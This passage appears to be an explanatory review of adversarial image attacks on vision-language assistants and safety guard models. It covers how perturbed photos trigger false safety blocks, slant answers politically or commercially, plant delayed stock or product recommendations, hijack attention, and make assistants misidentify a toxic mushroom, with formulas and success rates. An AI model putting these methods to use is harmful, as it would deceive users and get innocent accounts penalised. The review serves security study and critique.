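Guards also matter because a company whose main model is secret, and so hard to sabotage directly, might still screen requests with an open guard that anyone can download. Shi and colleagues assume full access to the guard's weights, citing open guards such as Llama Guard 3 Vision to justify the assumption. They do not show that any large assistant uses one unmodified.

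Shi and colleagues also call the threat of deliberate false alarms unexplored. That may be true for images, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) had already studied it for text in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. They searched for short strings that make a guard block any harmless request containing them. Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests. One shorter example is "buffs bombkup deton it". Shi and colleagues cite this paper, but as an example of research on harmful content that slips through. What is new in their work is how the attack gets into the user's request. An attacker who uses text has to insert the string, for instance by tampering with a template file on the user's computer, whereas users upload the image themselves.

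### Pulling a photo towards many unsafe images

One way the poster can build such an image is to adapt an earlier method, MLLM-Refusal, so that it raises the probability of the word "unsafe" over a list of guessed questions. However, the resulting image tends to fit the wording of those questions too closely.

Alternatively, the poster can ignore questions and move the photo's embedding towards that of one unsafe image, much as the death cap's embedding moved towards an oyster mushroom's. The perturbation then also picks up incidental features of the target. If the target shows a bloody knife on a kitchen table, an embedding close to it partly represents the table, which the guard does not classify as unsafe.

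Shi and colleagues therefore use a whole collection of unsafe images, in a method they call Unsafe Semantic Distillation (USD). Whatever the collected images have in common is more likely to be what the guard treats as unsafe. The first part of the method is a loss that falls as the photo gets closer to the collection:

$$L_{\text{distill}} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\frac{\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, z_j\big)}{\tau}\right)$$

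Here $f$ is the guard's vision encoder, $x+\delta$ is the perturbed photo, and $z_1$ to $z_N$ are the embeddings of the unsafe images. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ determines how much more the nearby unsafe images count than the distant ones. With a temperature of 0.1, for example, an unsafe image at a similarity of 0.5 has about 7.4 times as much influence as one at 0.3. A very low temperature would leave only the nearest image with any influence, as in the single-target method, while a very high one would give every image the same weight. At temperatures in between, several unsafe images influence the photo at once, and its embedding can move towards whichever of them are easiest to reach from its starting point.

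An embedding near those of unsafe images doesn't guarantee the verdict, because the guard's language model still has to interpret it. USD therefore adds a second loss, which checks what the guard would actually say:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \Big[-\log p_G\big(\text{unsafe} \mid x+\delta,\, q\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The first term is small when the guard gives "unsafe" a high probability for the guessed question $q$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program draws one guessed question and a small batch of unsafe images, then takes a PGD step. (The paper's pseudocode adds this step where its equation subtracts it. The equation must be right, since adding the step would increase the loss.)

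The user's question affects the guard's decision less than one might expect. Shi and colleagues build on an earlier finding that guards tend to block a whole request when one part of it looks strongly unsafe. If the photo looks unsafe enough, the guard will block the request even if the question is a harmless one about paint colours.

### The test on four guards

The experiments covered the open models Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. The researchers took 100 harmless photos each from TextVQA and VQAv2, keeping only photos that Llama Guard 3 Vision rated safe. The unsafe images came from two safety benchmarks. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 and 16/255.

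Each photo was then tested on whether it triggered the filter when paired with questions that the program had not used. Ten were generic, such as "What does this image depict?" Another ten were realistic requests that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each photo. For the van, these included removing the background, guessing the country from the licence plate, and writing a whimsical paragraph about a travelling artist who drives it. The realistic requests are the main test, because the person posting a photo cannot foresee them.

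USD succeeded on 70.4% to 85.9% of them, depending on the guard, the photos and the budget. The table gives averages over the two photo collections. "Single target" is a method by Zhao and colleagues that matches one unsafe image. Chain of Attack is a 2025 method that combines several strategies but also works towards a single target.

| Guard model | USD, 8/255 | USD, 16/255 | MLLM-Refusal, 16/255 | Chain of Attack, 16/255 | Single target, 16/255 |
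|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 79% | 84% | 68% | 64% | 55% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 76% | 79% | 61% | 57% | 53% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80% | 85% | 64% | 62% | 52% |
| ShieldVLM | 72% | 76% | 61% | 60% | 49% |

A single result has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, because each collection has 100 photos and the ten requests about each photo are not independent tests. ShieldVLM's apparent resistance could therefore be partly due to chance. USD's lead over the other methods is harder to attribute to chance, because it beat the best of them by 13 to 21 points with every guard, collection and budget.

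In the comparison, three of MLLM-Refusal's four success rates on realistic requests are the same for LLaVA-Guard and ShieldVLM, down to the decimal. Two models would rarely match that closely, so some of these figures may be copying errors. USD's results do not have this problem.

Attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision that relied on guessed questions were less effective when the requests were realistic. On TextVQA photos at 16/255, MLLM-Refusal caused a block for 96.5% of the questions it had used but only 68.7% of the realistic requests. USD's rate also fell, from 98.9% to 82.8%, so it depends somewhat on the wording, though less than its rivals do. Oddly, USD did slightly better on realistic requests than on generic questions in every setting. The guard may be more likely to block a request to alter a picture than a request to describe it, but the paper offers no explanation.

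Most of the effect comes from the image. When the researchers gave Llama Guard 3 Vision the photos perturbed by USD with no text, it still flagged 75% of those from TextVQA and 78% of those from VQAv2. With Chain of Attack, it flagged 54% and 57%. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, USD's photos were also close to the unsafe images and spread out among them, as the method was designed to make them.

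The test that varied the number of unsafe images should be the best evidence for using many of them. USD succeeded on 38% of realistic requests with one unsafe image, 82% with fifty and 85% with a hundred. The gain from fifty to a hundred is small enough that someone posting an image could do without the larger collection. Adding guessed questions stopped helping after about ten. The 38% is strangely low, though. Against the same guard at the default budget, MLLM-Refusal reached 67% to 69% with no unsafe images, and the two single-target methods reached 51% to 66%. USD with one unsafe image combines both approaches, so it should do at least about as well as either. Perhaps the one image was a poor choice, and using a bad target lowers the success rate more than using none.

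### Harmless photos with a false label

Someone who posts a harmless image can also choose which risk category the guard assigns to it. To do this, Shi and colleagues filled the collection of unsafe images with examples from one category, and they counted a success only if the guard assigned the harmless image to that category.

| Guard model | Category the poster wanted | Success on realistic requests |
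|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Violent crimes | 80.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Sex-related crimes | 79.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Violence, harm or cruelty | 76.7% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Sexual content | 77.3% |

These rates are only a few points below those for an unspecified "unsafe" verdict at the larger budget, so the poster can choose the label with little loss of success. Llama Guard's "sex-related crimes" category covers trafficking, sexual assault, harassment and prostitution, and is separate from erotica. A user who uploads the van photo could get a message that links it to one of these crimes.

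The label makes little difference if a service only returns an error, but it matters if the service treats categories differently, for example by ignoring a first offence in one category and locking the account for a first offence in another. The experiments covered only four categories. They did not include child sexual exploitation, the category that would probably have the worst consequences, and reference images for it would be illegal to possess in most countries.

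### Limits of the attack

The perturbations rarely worked on guards other than the one they were computed for, with success rates of 0.7% to 3.7%. For example, images made for Llama Guard 3 Vision set off LLaVA-Guard in 0.9% of cases and Qwen-Guard in 3.7%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different vision encoders. Like Shao and colleagues, they present it as an advantage for a saboteur.

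The results for the four open guards give little sign that the attack would transfer to other filters, which is the main reason for everyone else not to be too alarmed. The researchers name OpenAI's moderation service as an example of a guard, but they did not attack it or any other commercial filter, and such an attack would depend on transfer. The realistic target is a service that runs one of the four open models as published. Even a customised copy might behave differently, and the experiments did not include one.

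Without a perturbation, the guards raised false alarms in only 0.0% to 0.4% of cases, but Zhang, Guan and colleagues note that this low rate results from filtering and is little guide to how often guards err in normal use. The researchers had already removed photos that Llama Guard 3 Vision considered unsafe, and they replaced any request that set off a false alarm on a clean photo. The filtering is reasonable in a test of the attack, because it ensures that the perturbation caused the block. However, it means that a user can't rely on the low rate to judge whether a blocked photo is perturbed or the guard is overcautious.

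Shi and colleagues describe the altered photos as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but their measurements make that less certain. They used LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a greater difference. The perturbed photos scored 0.21 at a budget of 8/255 and 0.31 at 16/255. Shi and colleagues call these values low but give no baseline, such as the score for an ordinary compressed copy of the same photo. They also did not test whether people could see the change.

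LPIPS may exaggerate the difference, since a perturbation is designed to disturb a neural network's features and could affect the network LPIPS uses more than it affects human vision. Still, 16/255 is about 6% of the full brightness range, and changes of that size can look like grain on a clear sky or a white wall. A casual viewer would probably not notice, but someone comparing the photo with the original might well see a difference. The smaller budget is also the safer choice for the poster, since it lowers the success rate by only three to five percentage points on average. At that budget, the attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision survived compression and blur more than 60% of the time.

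### Accounts suspended over innocent images

A blocked request is an annoyance, but a user whose account is suspended can lose years of photos or a business. The service would penalize the user who uploaded the image, not the person who posted it online. Shi and colleagues write that a service "may escalate enforcement" after such false alarms, but they tested only the guards' classifications, not how any service responds to them.

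There is evidence that innocent people have lost their accounts because of automated filters. None of the cases below is known to have involved a perturbation, but they show what a false alarm can lead to, whatever its cause.

The Google case is the best documented. In February 2021, according to the digital-rights group EFF, Google's software flagged photos that two fathers had taken of their small children's genital infections at the request of medical professionals. Google reported both men to the authorities, and they lost their accounts. Police in San Francisco and Houston soon cleared them, but Google refused to restore the San Francisco father's account even after he sent it a document saying that no crime had occurred. EFF campaigns against this kind of scanning, but it also cites LinkedIn's own review of 75 accounts reported to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 because files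 matched known abuse material. LinkedIn's manual check confirmed 31 of the cases.

In the largest recent case, Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, admitted in July 2026 that it had wrongly banned thousands of users since May. Its chief technology officer counted about 200 bans over grid-like images, such as chessboards, and about 8,000 over other harmless images, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) reports that one user said Discord had flagged a screenshot from the game Minecraft as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account.

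Discord's filter compares uploads with known harmful material and probably isn't a guard model of the kind Shi and colleagues attacked. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes perceptual hashing, a common technique for such comparisons. The software shrinks the image to a small greyscale version and records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. A perturbation designed for a guard's encoder would be unlikely to produce a match, since much of it disappears when the image shrinks. Somebody could compute a different perturbation to produce a match, but USD is no evidence that it would work.

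Discord expects some false matches, and its normal procedure is to pause a user's uploads while an employee looks at the image. According to the company's statement in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), a bug caused users to be banned instead and then kept the bans from lifting automatically. Discord said it had restored every account, though a note that other users attached to its post disputed this.

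Cases at Meta are harder to interpret because the company rarely explains them. In July 2026 it disabled the Instagram account of a 19-year-old sports photographer with nearly 20,000 followers, saying his content broke its rules on the sexualization of children. PetaPixel's *Sports Photographer Has Instagram Account Wrongfully Banned by Meta* (2026) reports that Meta rejected his appeal and restored the account only after a television station contacted the company. Meta acknowledged the error but did not answer questions about the cause. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* describes a similar accusation against a young woman whose account showed her dogs. Meta told her family, "We got this wrong." A great-grandmother in Boston 25 News' *More than devastating* suspects a family photo was the cause, but she never learned what Meta objected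 to. It is unclear in all three cases whether a particular image set off the filter.

Human review would probably work better for perturbed photos than it did in the Google case. The fathers' pictures did show naked children, so a reviewer needed to know about the doctors to judge them correctly, and Google's employees misjudged them. A perturbed photo of a van still looks like a van to a person, so any employee who opens it can see that it shows no violent crime. Much of the potential harm therefore depends on whether a person looks at the image before the service punishes the user. The photographer said that when he tried to reach someone at Meta, he got only one AI assistant after another. Whether users have a right to more than an AI assistant is a legal question.

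## Images that slant answers or plant a message

A perturbed image can make an assistant give an ordinary-looking answer that serves whoever posted the image, as well as trigger refusals and blocks. The assistant may describe a falling share price favourably, or recommend a particular phone long after the user has stopped talking about the picture.

### An instruction made of pixels

In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (USENIX Security, August 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues perturbed pictures so that models answered questions about them with a tone or opinion chosen by the person posting the picture. One picture is a chart of a share price that drops sharply at the end. When they asked LLaVA how the drop could affect investor confidence, it replied that investors might worry about further losses. With a perturbed copy of the chart, it called the drop an opportunity to buy at a lower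 price. With another, it added that some companies, "like Bitconnect" (a cryptocurrency scheme), might be resilient.

Perturbing an image can give a model's answer a political slant. LLaVA described the armed men in an unaltered photo as probably soldiers and said that it could not tell what they were fighting for. It described them as a liberation army fighting for freedom when given one perturbed copy, and as terrorists who were "likely members of the Taliban" when given another.

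The perturbation acts as a soft prompt. A language model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers, and engineers with access to the model can adjust these numbers directly until the model behaves as they want. The adjusted numbers are a soft prompt, and they don't have to match any sentence. An attacker can't type a soft prompt into somebody else's chat, but a VLM's visual tokens reach the language model in the same format as words, so whoever controls an image's pixels partly controls the numbers the model receives.

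### Teaching an image a tone

An attack that plants a fixed sentence can use the same target answer for every question, but a tone has no fixed wording, so Zhang and colleagues first had to collect examples of it. For each of 15 photos, ChatGPT wrote 100 questions about the main object and then answered them following an instruction such as "Answer the following questions about the image with a positive spin." If fewer than 80% of the answers had the intended property, the researchers generated a new set. They used 40% of the question-answer pairs to compute the perturbation and the rest for testing.

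The program then looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{i} L\big(M(x+\delta,\, q_i),\; y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{32}{255}$$

Here $y_i$ is the slanted answer to question $q_i$, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Each question has its own target answer, whereas attacks that plant a sentence use one target for all questions. One answer about a lake may concern the season and another the mountains, but they share the same slant. The perturbation therefore fits all the answers best if it carries the slant and lets the content depend on the image and the question. PGD ran for 2,000 rounds, taking 1 to 3.5 hours per image, depending on the model.

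The budget is four times the usual 8/255, so the change is much easier to see.

### How often the slant took hold

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve objectives on three open models. They used a classifier trained on tweets to assess tone and ChatGPT to assess political bias and advertising, and they counted a link only if the answer contained it exactly. The table shows how often answers had the intended property before and after the perturbation.

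| What the poster wants | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Republican slant | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
| Democratic slant | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |
| Answer in Spanish | 0% → 80% | 0% → 21% | 0% → 37% |
| Advertisement for Bitconnect | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |
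| The poster's link | 0% → 22% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 31% |

Most of these rates are below one half, so a user who asks several questions will probably get a mix of slanted and ordinary answers. Negative answers became only slightly more common on LLaVA and became rarer on InstructBLIP. The table leaves out three objectives with very high scores (neutral tone, formal style and English) because the models mostly behaved that way already. For instance, MiniGPT-4's score of 70% for neutral answers is only four points above its score on unaltered photos.

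The researchers also gave the models the same instructions in plain text for comparison. They call the two methods' results comparable for all twelve objectives, which overstates how well the images worked. MiniGPT-4 answered informally 60% of the time when the instruction was in text and 18% of the time when it was in the image.

More surprisingly, a perturbed image sometimes worked better than a typed instruction. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when the text asked for it and 21% of the time with the perturbed image. InstructBLIP advertised Bitconnect 1% of the time with the text instruction and 49% with the image. The researchers suspect that training on image descriptions had suppressed abilities of the underlying language model, and that the perturbed image brings them back. If so, a provider can't estimate the risk by checking which typed instructions its model obeys. But these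 old models followed instructions badly, and the difference may be smaller in a current assistant that writes Spanish whenever a user asks.

Smaller perturbations worked less well. At 16/255, MiniGPT-4 gave positive answers 26% of the time. The increase is hard to judge because the paper gives the rate for unaltered photos as 18% in one place and 8% in another. The researchers also tried limiting the total change to the image instead of the change to each colour value. The strictest total limit, which earlier research suggests makes changes less noticeable than 16/255 does, produced 25% positive answers, and the loosest produced 83%.

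### Whether the answer still fits the picture

A slanted answer is useful to the poster only if it still answers the user's question. Zhang and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT to check whether each reply was relevant to the object in the photo and answered the question. About 96% of the replies passed, while none of the replies to jailbreak images with the same perturbation budget did. The target models also usually confirmed that the original label still described the perturbed photo. LLaVA did so for 96% of perturbed photos and 100% of unaltered ones, and InstructBLIP for 83% and 93%.

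These checks show that the replies stayed on topic, not that they were correct, so a slanted answer could pass while containing an invented fact. For example, the claim that the armed men belong to the Taliban is relevant to the photo and answers the question, but nothing in the photo supports it.

A third check compared image embeddings. If a perturbation leaves the content alone, the embedding should stay about as close to the original as it does after a harmless edit, such as a flip or a blur. For MiniGPT-4, the average similarity to the original was 0.685 after harmless edits, 0.580 after the perturbation and 0.535 for unrelated images. For both MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the score for perturbed photos is closer to the score for unrelated images than to the score for edited ones, though the researchers describe the perturbed photos as slightly less similar than the edited ones. The perturbation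 probably removes some of the picture's content, and the test questions may have been too easy to reveal the loss.

### Transfer to other models

Perturbations computed on one version of MiniGPT-4 also affected two smaller versions, as well as LLaVA and InstructBLIP. On these models, they produced positive answers 39% of the time on average and negative answers 33% of the time, both well above the rates for unaltered photos. Tone transferred more easily than the refusals in Shao and colleagues' experiments, which almost never carried over to another model.

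Zhang and colleagues saved ten stages of each perturbation and reported the one that worked best, which makes the attack look more effective. This may explain why InstructBLIP gave more negative answers with perturbations made for MiniGPT-4 (42%) than with those made for InstructBLIP itself (18%). They also tested only tone, so it is unclear whether perturbations that produce a political slant or a link would also transfer between models.

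On GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the test, positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative ones rose from 5% to 6%. Neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but someone posting an image gains little from making answers more neutral. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that someone could slant ChatGPT's answers this way.

### A message that waits for its subject

An image that slants answers does so from the first one. The poster may prefer an image that does nothing suspicious until the conversation reaches a profitable subject. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) relies on the image normally staying in the conversation, where the model processes it again at every turn, even after the user has switched from a landmark to sourdough bread.

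In one scenario, a user finds a striking photo of a little-known landmark online and asks an assistant where it is. The assistant answers correctly and helps with other things. Much later, the user asks which stock to buy, and the assistant replies, "You should buy GameStop (GME) stock immediately." The other prepared messages recommend a Motorola phone, a vote for the National Freedom Party and an "Apple iCar", which doesn't exist.

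The program has to produce two behaviours with a single perturbation:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \log p\big(y_a \mid q_a,\, x+\delta\big) + \log p\big(y_t \mid c^{(k)},\, q_t,\, x+\delta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

The first term rewards the correct answer $y_a$ to the opening question $q_a$ ("Where is this place?"). Schlarmann and Hein call this benign anchoring. The second term rewards the prepared message $y_t$ when the user asks the trigger question $q_t$ ("Which stock should I buy?") after an earlier conversation $c^{(k)}$. Without the first term, the program could satisfy the second with an image that makes the model recommend GameStop whatever the user asks.

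The poster also doesn't know how long the user will chat before asking about stocks. The program therefore varies the length of $c^{(k)}$ so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the trigger question coming at one particular point. It starts with only the opening exchange, adds another exchange every five rounds, and goes back to only the opening exchange once the conversation has eight turns.

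### How long the message survives

The researchers tested conversations of up to 27 turns, more than three times as long as any the program had used. They used 20 landmark photos for the stock and party messages and 20 everyday photos for the phone and the car. One set of conversations jumped between subjects, several of which the program had used. Another set also jumped between subjects but used entirely new questions, and a third consisted of questions about planning a holiday. The model wrote all its own replies. An attack counted as successful only if the message appeared after the trigger question and no part of it appeared in any earlier reply. A reply that also named a competitor, such as Nvidia or Samsung, counted as a failure.

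Schlarmann and Hein plot the attack's success rates as curves and mostly describe them by comparing one with another. The attack worked on at least some photos for every model and every message, and the message still appeared after conversations of more than 10,000 tokens. Rewording both the opening question and the trigger question lowered the success rate slightly.

| Model | How it fared |
|---|---|
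| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | Generally easier to manipulate than its successor |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | Generally more resistant than Qwen2.5-VL |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (8 billion) | Most susceptible in most conversations on mixed subjects |

The paper calls LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 the "least robust" model in holiday conversations, but the same sentence contrasts this with the model's weakness on mixed subjects, so "least" may be a mistake for "most".

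In a comparison on Qwen3-VL using the GameStop message, an attack like the one Schlarmann and Hein published in 2023, with one question and one target, failed almost completely after the first turn. Adding the correct opening answer helped in very short conversations. Using a fixed eight-turn conversation improved results at most lengths, and varying the length worked best, especially after several turns. When the message appeared too soon, it was usually near the beginning, so a longer chat added little to the poster's risk of exposure.

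The poster can also choose which photos to publish. If the attack works on six of twenty photos, a poster with access to the model can test all twenty and upload only those six. The chance that a user gets the message can therefore be higher than the 30% success rate, and a moderate rate mostly means that the poster needs more computing. The user's wording and the randomness in the model's replies can still make the attack fail after publication.

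Perturbations computed on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers derived from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. A company that adapts a public model may therefore be exposed even if it keeps its version secret. Schlarmann and Hein did not attack models available only through a provider's service, and they call doing so an open challenge.

### Holding one reply across every question

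A delayed message works only if the model responds to the user's question. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the model ignore the question, so it gives the same reply whatever the user asks.

When a language model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token counts. The model does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Wang and colleagues first examined an ordinary PGD attack on InternVL-2.5, an open model, and found that some heads' attention shifted from the question to the image as the attack progressed. When they then asked new questions, the image still dominated those heads' attention in cases where the attack worked, but not in cases where it failed.

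Their method rewards that pattern directly. It adds a penalty to the usual loss $L_{\text{reply}}$, which is low when the wanted reply is likely:

$$L = L_{\text{reply}} + \lambda \sum_{h}\sum_{y} \max\left(0,\; 1.5 - \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{image}\to y}}{\bar{A}_{\text{text}\to y}}\right)^2$$

The sums run over the selected attention heads $h$ and the tokens $y$ of the wanted reply. $\bar{A}_{\text{image}\to y}$ is the average attention that an image token receives while the model writes $y$, and $\bar{A}_{\text{text}\to y}$ is the average for a question token. The penalty is 0.25 when the ratio is 1 and zero when the ratio is 1.5 or above, so the program stops pushing heads whose attention is already weighted towards the image.

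A simplified calculation in the paper suggests why this helps. Let $\Delta(q)$ be the lead that the next token of the wanted reply has over its closest competitor when the user asks $q$. For a different question $q'$,

$$|\Delta(q') - \Delta(q)| \le C \sum_{j} A_{j \to y}$$

The sum is the total attention paid to the question's tokens, and $C$ is a constant. If that total is small, a new question can't change the lead by much, and the wanted token stays ahead. The calculation assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near the original question, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't guarantee the result.

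The experiments used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and counted a reply as a success only if it matched the target character for character. The table shows averages over five target replies, for reworded versions of the original question and for unrelated questions taken from other images.

| Model | PGD, reworded | PGD, unrelated | Attention Hijacking, reworded | Attention Hijacking, unrelated |
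|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 52% | 24% | 86% | 67% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 34% | 4% | 97% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 12% | 2% | 79% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 83% | 30% | 89% | 65% |

Removing the attention penalty cut the attack's success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14% on InternVL-2.5, with "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." as the target. This is better evidence for the mechanism than observed attention patterns, because the test changes only the attention penalty. In the same setting, the full attack still succeeded on 93% of unrelated questions when the perturbation was limited to 8/255, and on 74% at 4/255.

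However, the comparison with PGD exaggerates the method's advantage over well-prepared attacks, because Wang and colleagues did not test it against one that uses many guessed questions, such as MLLM-Refusal, which uses fifty. The method's clearer advantage is that it needs very few guesses. A perturbation computed for a single question succeeded on 96% of unrelated questions, and using more than three questions slightly reduced success.

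The target replies also limit how much these numbers show about manipulation. They are "None.", "Hello, Good morning.", a request to repeat the question and two refusals. All of them would be strange answers to most questions, and only the refusals would pass for normal behaviour. In a separate test, the attack made the model answer questions about objects with "No, there is nothing in the image", which a user who can see the picture would be unlikely to believe. A judge model rated 96% of the attacked model's answers to new questions as wrong.

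The method's effect persists because it weakens the question's influence on the answer. A believable slanted answer depends on the question's content, so the method is poorly suited to propaganda, though it works well for producing refusals. The attack also transferred weakly to other models.

### Disturbing an answer is easier than planting one

The success rates above come from quite different tests, and some attack studies use looser ones. If a model correctly describes an image of a dog in a field but describes the perturbed copy as a collage of text fragments, the attack has changed the answer without delivering any message. Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two outcomes separately in *VisInject*.

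Liu and Lao combined two existing attacks. The first computes an artificial-looking image that pushes several open models towards a chosen phrase, whichever of sixty questions the user asks. The second uses a trained network to convert that image into a faint perturbation, which someone posting a photo can add to it within a budget of 16/255. They tested seven phrases, seven photos and three groups of models, and compared 6,615 pairs of replies to clean and perturbed photos.

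| What happened to the answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed, as measured by a text-comparison program | 66.4% |
| The answer changed substantially or completely, as judged by a language model | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the poster's message appeared | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The message appeared word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The first rate is almost ninety times the third. Even the 0.756% includes loose matches, such as the word "PRESIDENT" when the person posting the image wanted a message about an election. Most of the few messages that got through appeared with screenshots and documents, where a user might expect a web address or an account number anyway.

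The 66.4% average combines very different results across the models. One of the four, BLIP-2, gave exactly the same replies to clean and perturbed photos in all 2,205 of its pairs, a third of the total. The other three together therefore changed their wording in more than 99% of cases. Excluding BLIP-2, traces of the message appeared in about 1.1% of pairs, so its resistance doesn't explain why the message appeared so much less often than the wording changed. Changed wording also isn't always damage, since the program counts harmless rephrasing too.

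Liu and Lao used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge whether the message had appeared. They report that it agreed well with a "human labeller", but the labeller was another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even so, the judge's errors would have to be very large to account for a gap of this size.

The low planting rate is partly due to the method. The network in the second step carries over the general content of an image, and Liu and Lao acknowledge that it erases some of the message. Attacks that compute the pixels directly for the target model control the words more closely. Attention Hijacking's 96% on InternVL-2.5 counts exact replies, so it is a planting rate in Liu and Lao's sense. The GameStop test requires the message and also penalizes early leaks. *VisInject* therefore doesn't refute either result.

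Liu and Lao's warning applies to studies that count any unusual answer as a success. They include Schlarmann and Hein's 2023 captioning attack in the literature they criticise, but that attack's success rates counted captions that contained the planted sentence. The criticism better fits an attack on tone that produced 70% neutral answers, compared with 66% for unaltered photos. To judge a success rate, a reader needs to know what the model said without the perturbation and whether the perturbed image produced the poster's words or just different ones.

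A perturbed image can hurt the user even if it fails to plant the poster's message. For example, an image meant to advertise a website might instead make the model describe the wrong medicine when someone asks about a label. The difference between disrupting an answer and planting a message matters most for claims about manipulation, where the poster wants people to believe or buy something specific.

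### What a user would notice

None of these studies tested whether ordinary users notice an attack. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether people find slanted answers plausible and persuasive. Schlarmann and Hein did ask four people to rate replies, but only from conversations that their program had already counted as successful. The four agreed with the program about where the message appeared, and they rated 95.2% of the ordinary replies as helpful. But they saw only 28 ordinary replies, chosen one turn at a time, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a whole conversation would feel.

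When a perturbed image makes the assistant refuse a question, the user gets no answer rather than a false one. The user will notice the refusal but may blame it on the assistant's rules.

Slanted answers are probably the hardest to notice, because they address the question and many pictures allow more than one reasonable interpretation. A user told that a falling share price is a buying opportunity has no neutral answer to compare it with. Cruder changes are easier to spot. A sudden switch to Spanish would puzzle most users, and an advertisement or a link gives them a name to look up. Whoever posts the image therefore has a reason to prefer a mild slant, even if each answer is less likely to persuade.

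Users can see a delayed message, but they would have difficulty tracing it to the image it came from. The landmark photo may be 25 questions back by the time the user asks about phones, and nothing in the reply refers to it. The models also invented support for their recommendations. Qwen2.5-VL listed detailed specifications for the Motorola phone, which was released after the model, and most of the specifications the researchers checked were false. Such details can make the answer more convincing to someone who doesn't check them.

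The published conversations also contain obvious oddities. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 recommended GameStop and added that it had bought some shares earlier that day. Qwen2.5-VL began an answer about email with "You cannot organize your email inbox using this picture." In a conversation the paper presents as a success, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac as a car, then explained that the iMac is a desktop computer.

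A user who doubts the recommendation can ask for stock tips again in a new chat without the photo, and the GameStop advice should disappear. This test doesn't help with a slanted answer about a picture, because the user has to upload the picture again to ask the question.

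## Images that commercial assistants misread

Making a commercial assistant mistake one picture for another is much easier than making it refuse, raise a false alarm or give a slanted answer. The perturbations that cause those other effects work mainly on models that anyone can download, and an attempt to slant GPT-4o's answers failed. The fullest evidence of misread images comes from *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, which Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They got Grok to approve a death cap as food.

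### An honest answer about another picture

In this kind of attack, the assistant answers helpfully and truthfully, as its provider trained it to, about the picture as its encoder represents it. The user sees a different picture and applies the answer to that one. Zhang and colleagues call this "AI authority laundering", because a stranger's false claim reaches the user as the judgment of a trusted assistant. The attack depends on the assistant's good reputation, since an attacker would gain little by misleading Grok about mushrooms if people already expected it to lie about them.

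To find the upper limit of such attacks, the researchers imagine a "perception oracle", an attacker who decides exactly what the model perceives. The attacker picks one image for the user and another for the model, and in some cases also writes the question. The attack succeeds if the user's image looks ordinary and an honest answer about the model's image serves the attacker. In the mushroom example, the honest answer about an oyster mushroom is that it is safe to eat.

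Even this attacker can only get answers that some picture would justify, so a photo of Elon Musk can't make an assistant with access to the news say that he has died. The same limit should help users who name what they are asking about. Suppose a photo shows Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and the model mistakes it for a vitamin supplement. If the user asks "Can I take this while pregnant?", the model has to identify the drug from the image, but if the user asks about Roaccutane by name, it can answer from general knowledge.

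A real perturbation gives the person posting the image less control than the imagined attacker has. It may not move the embedding far enough, or may move it towards something other than the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore first look for a pair of images and a question that would work if the attacker had perfect control, and only then compute the pixels.

### Computing the image on public encoders

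Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 rounds of PGD on most images to match the target's embedding on several public CLIP encoders, usually with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also altered the image at random during the search, which makes a perturbation less dependent on the exact encoders used.

Because CLIP also computes embeddings for text, the target can be a phrase instead of a picture, such as "fake news".

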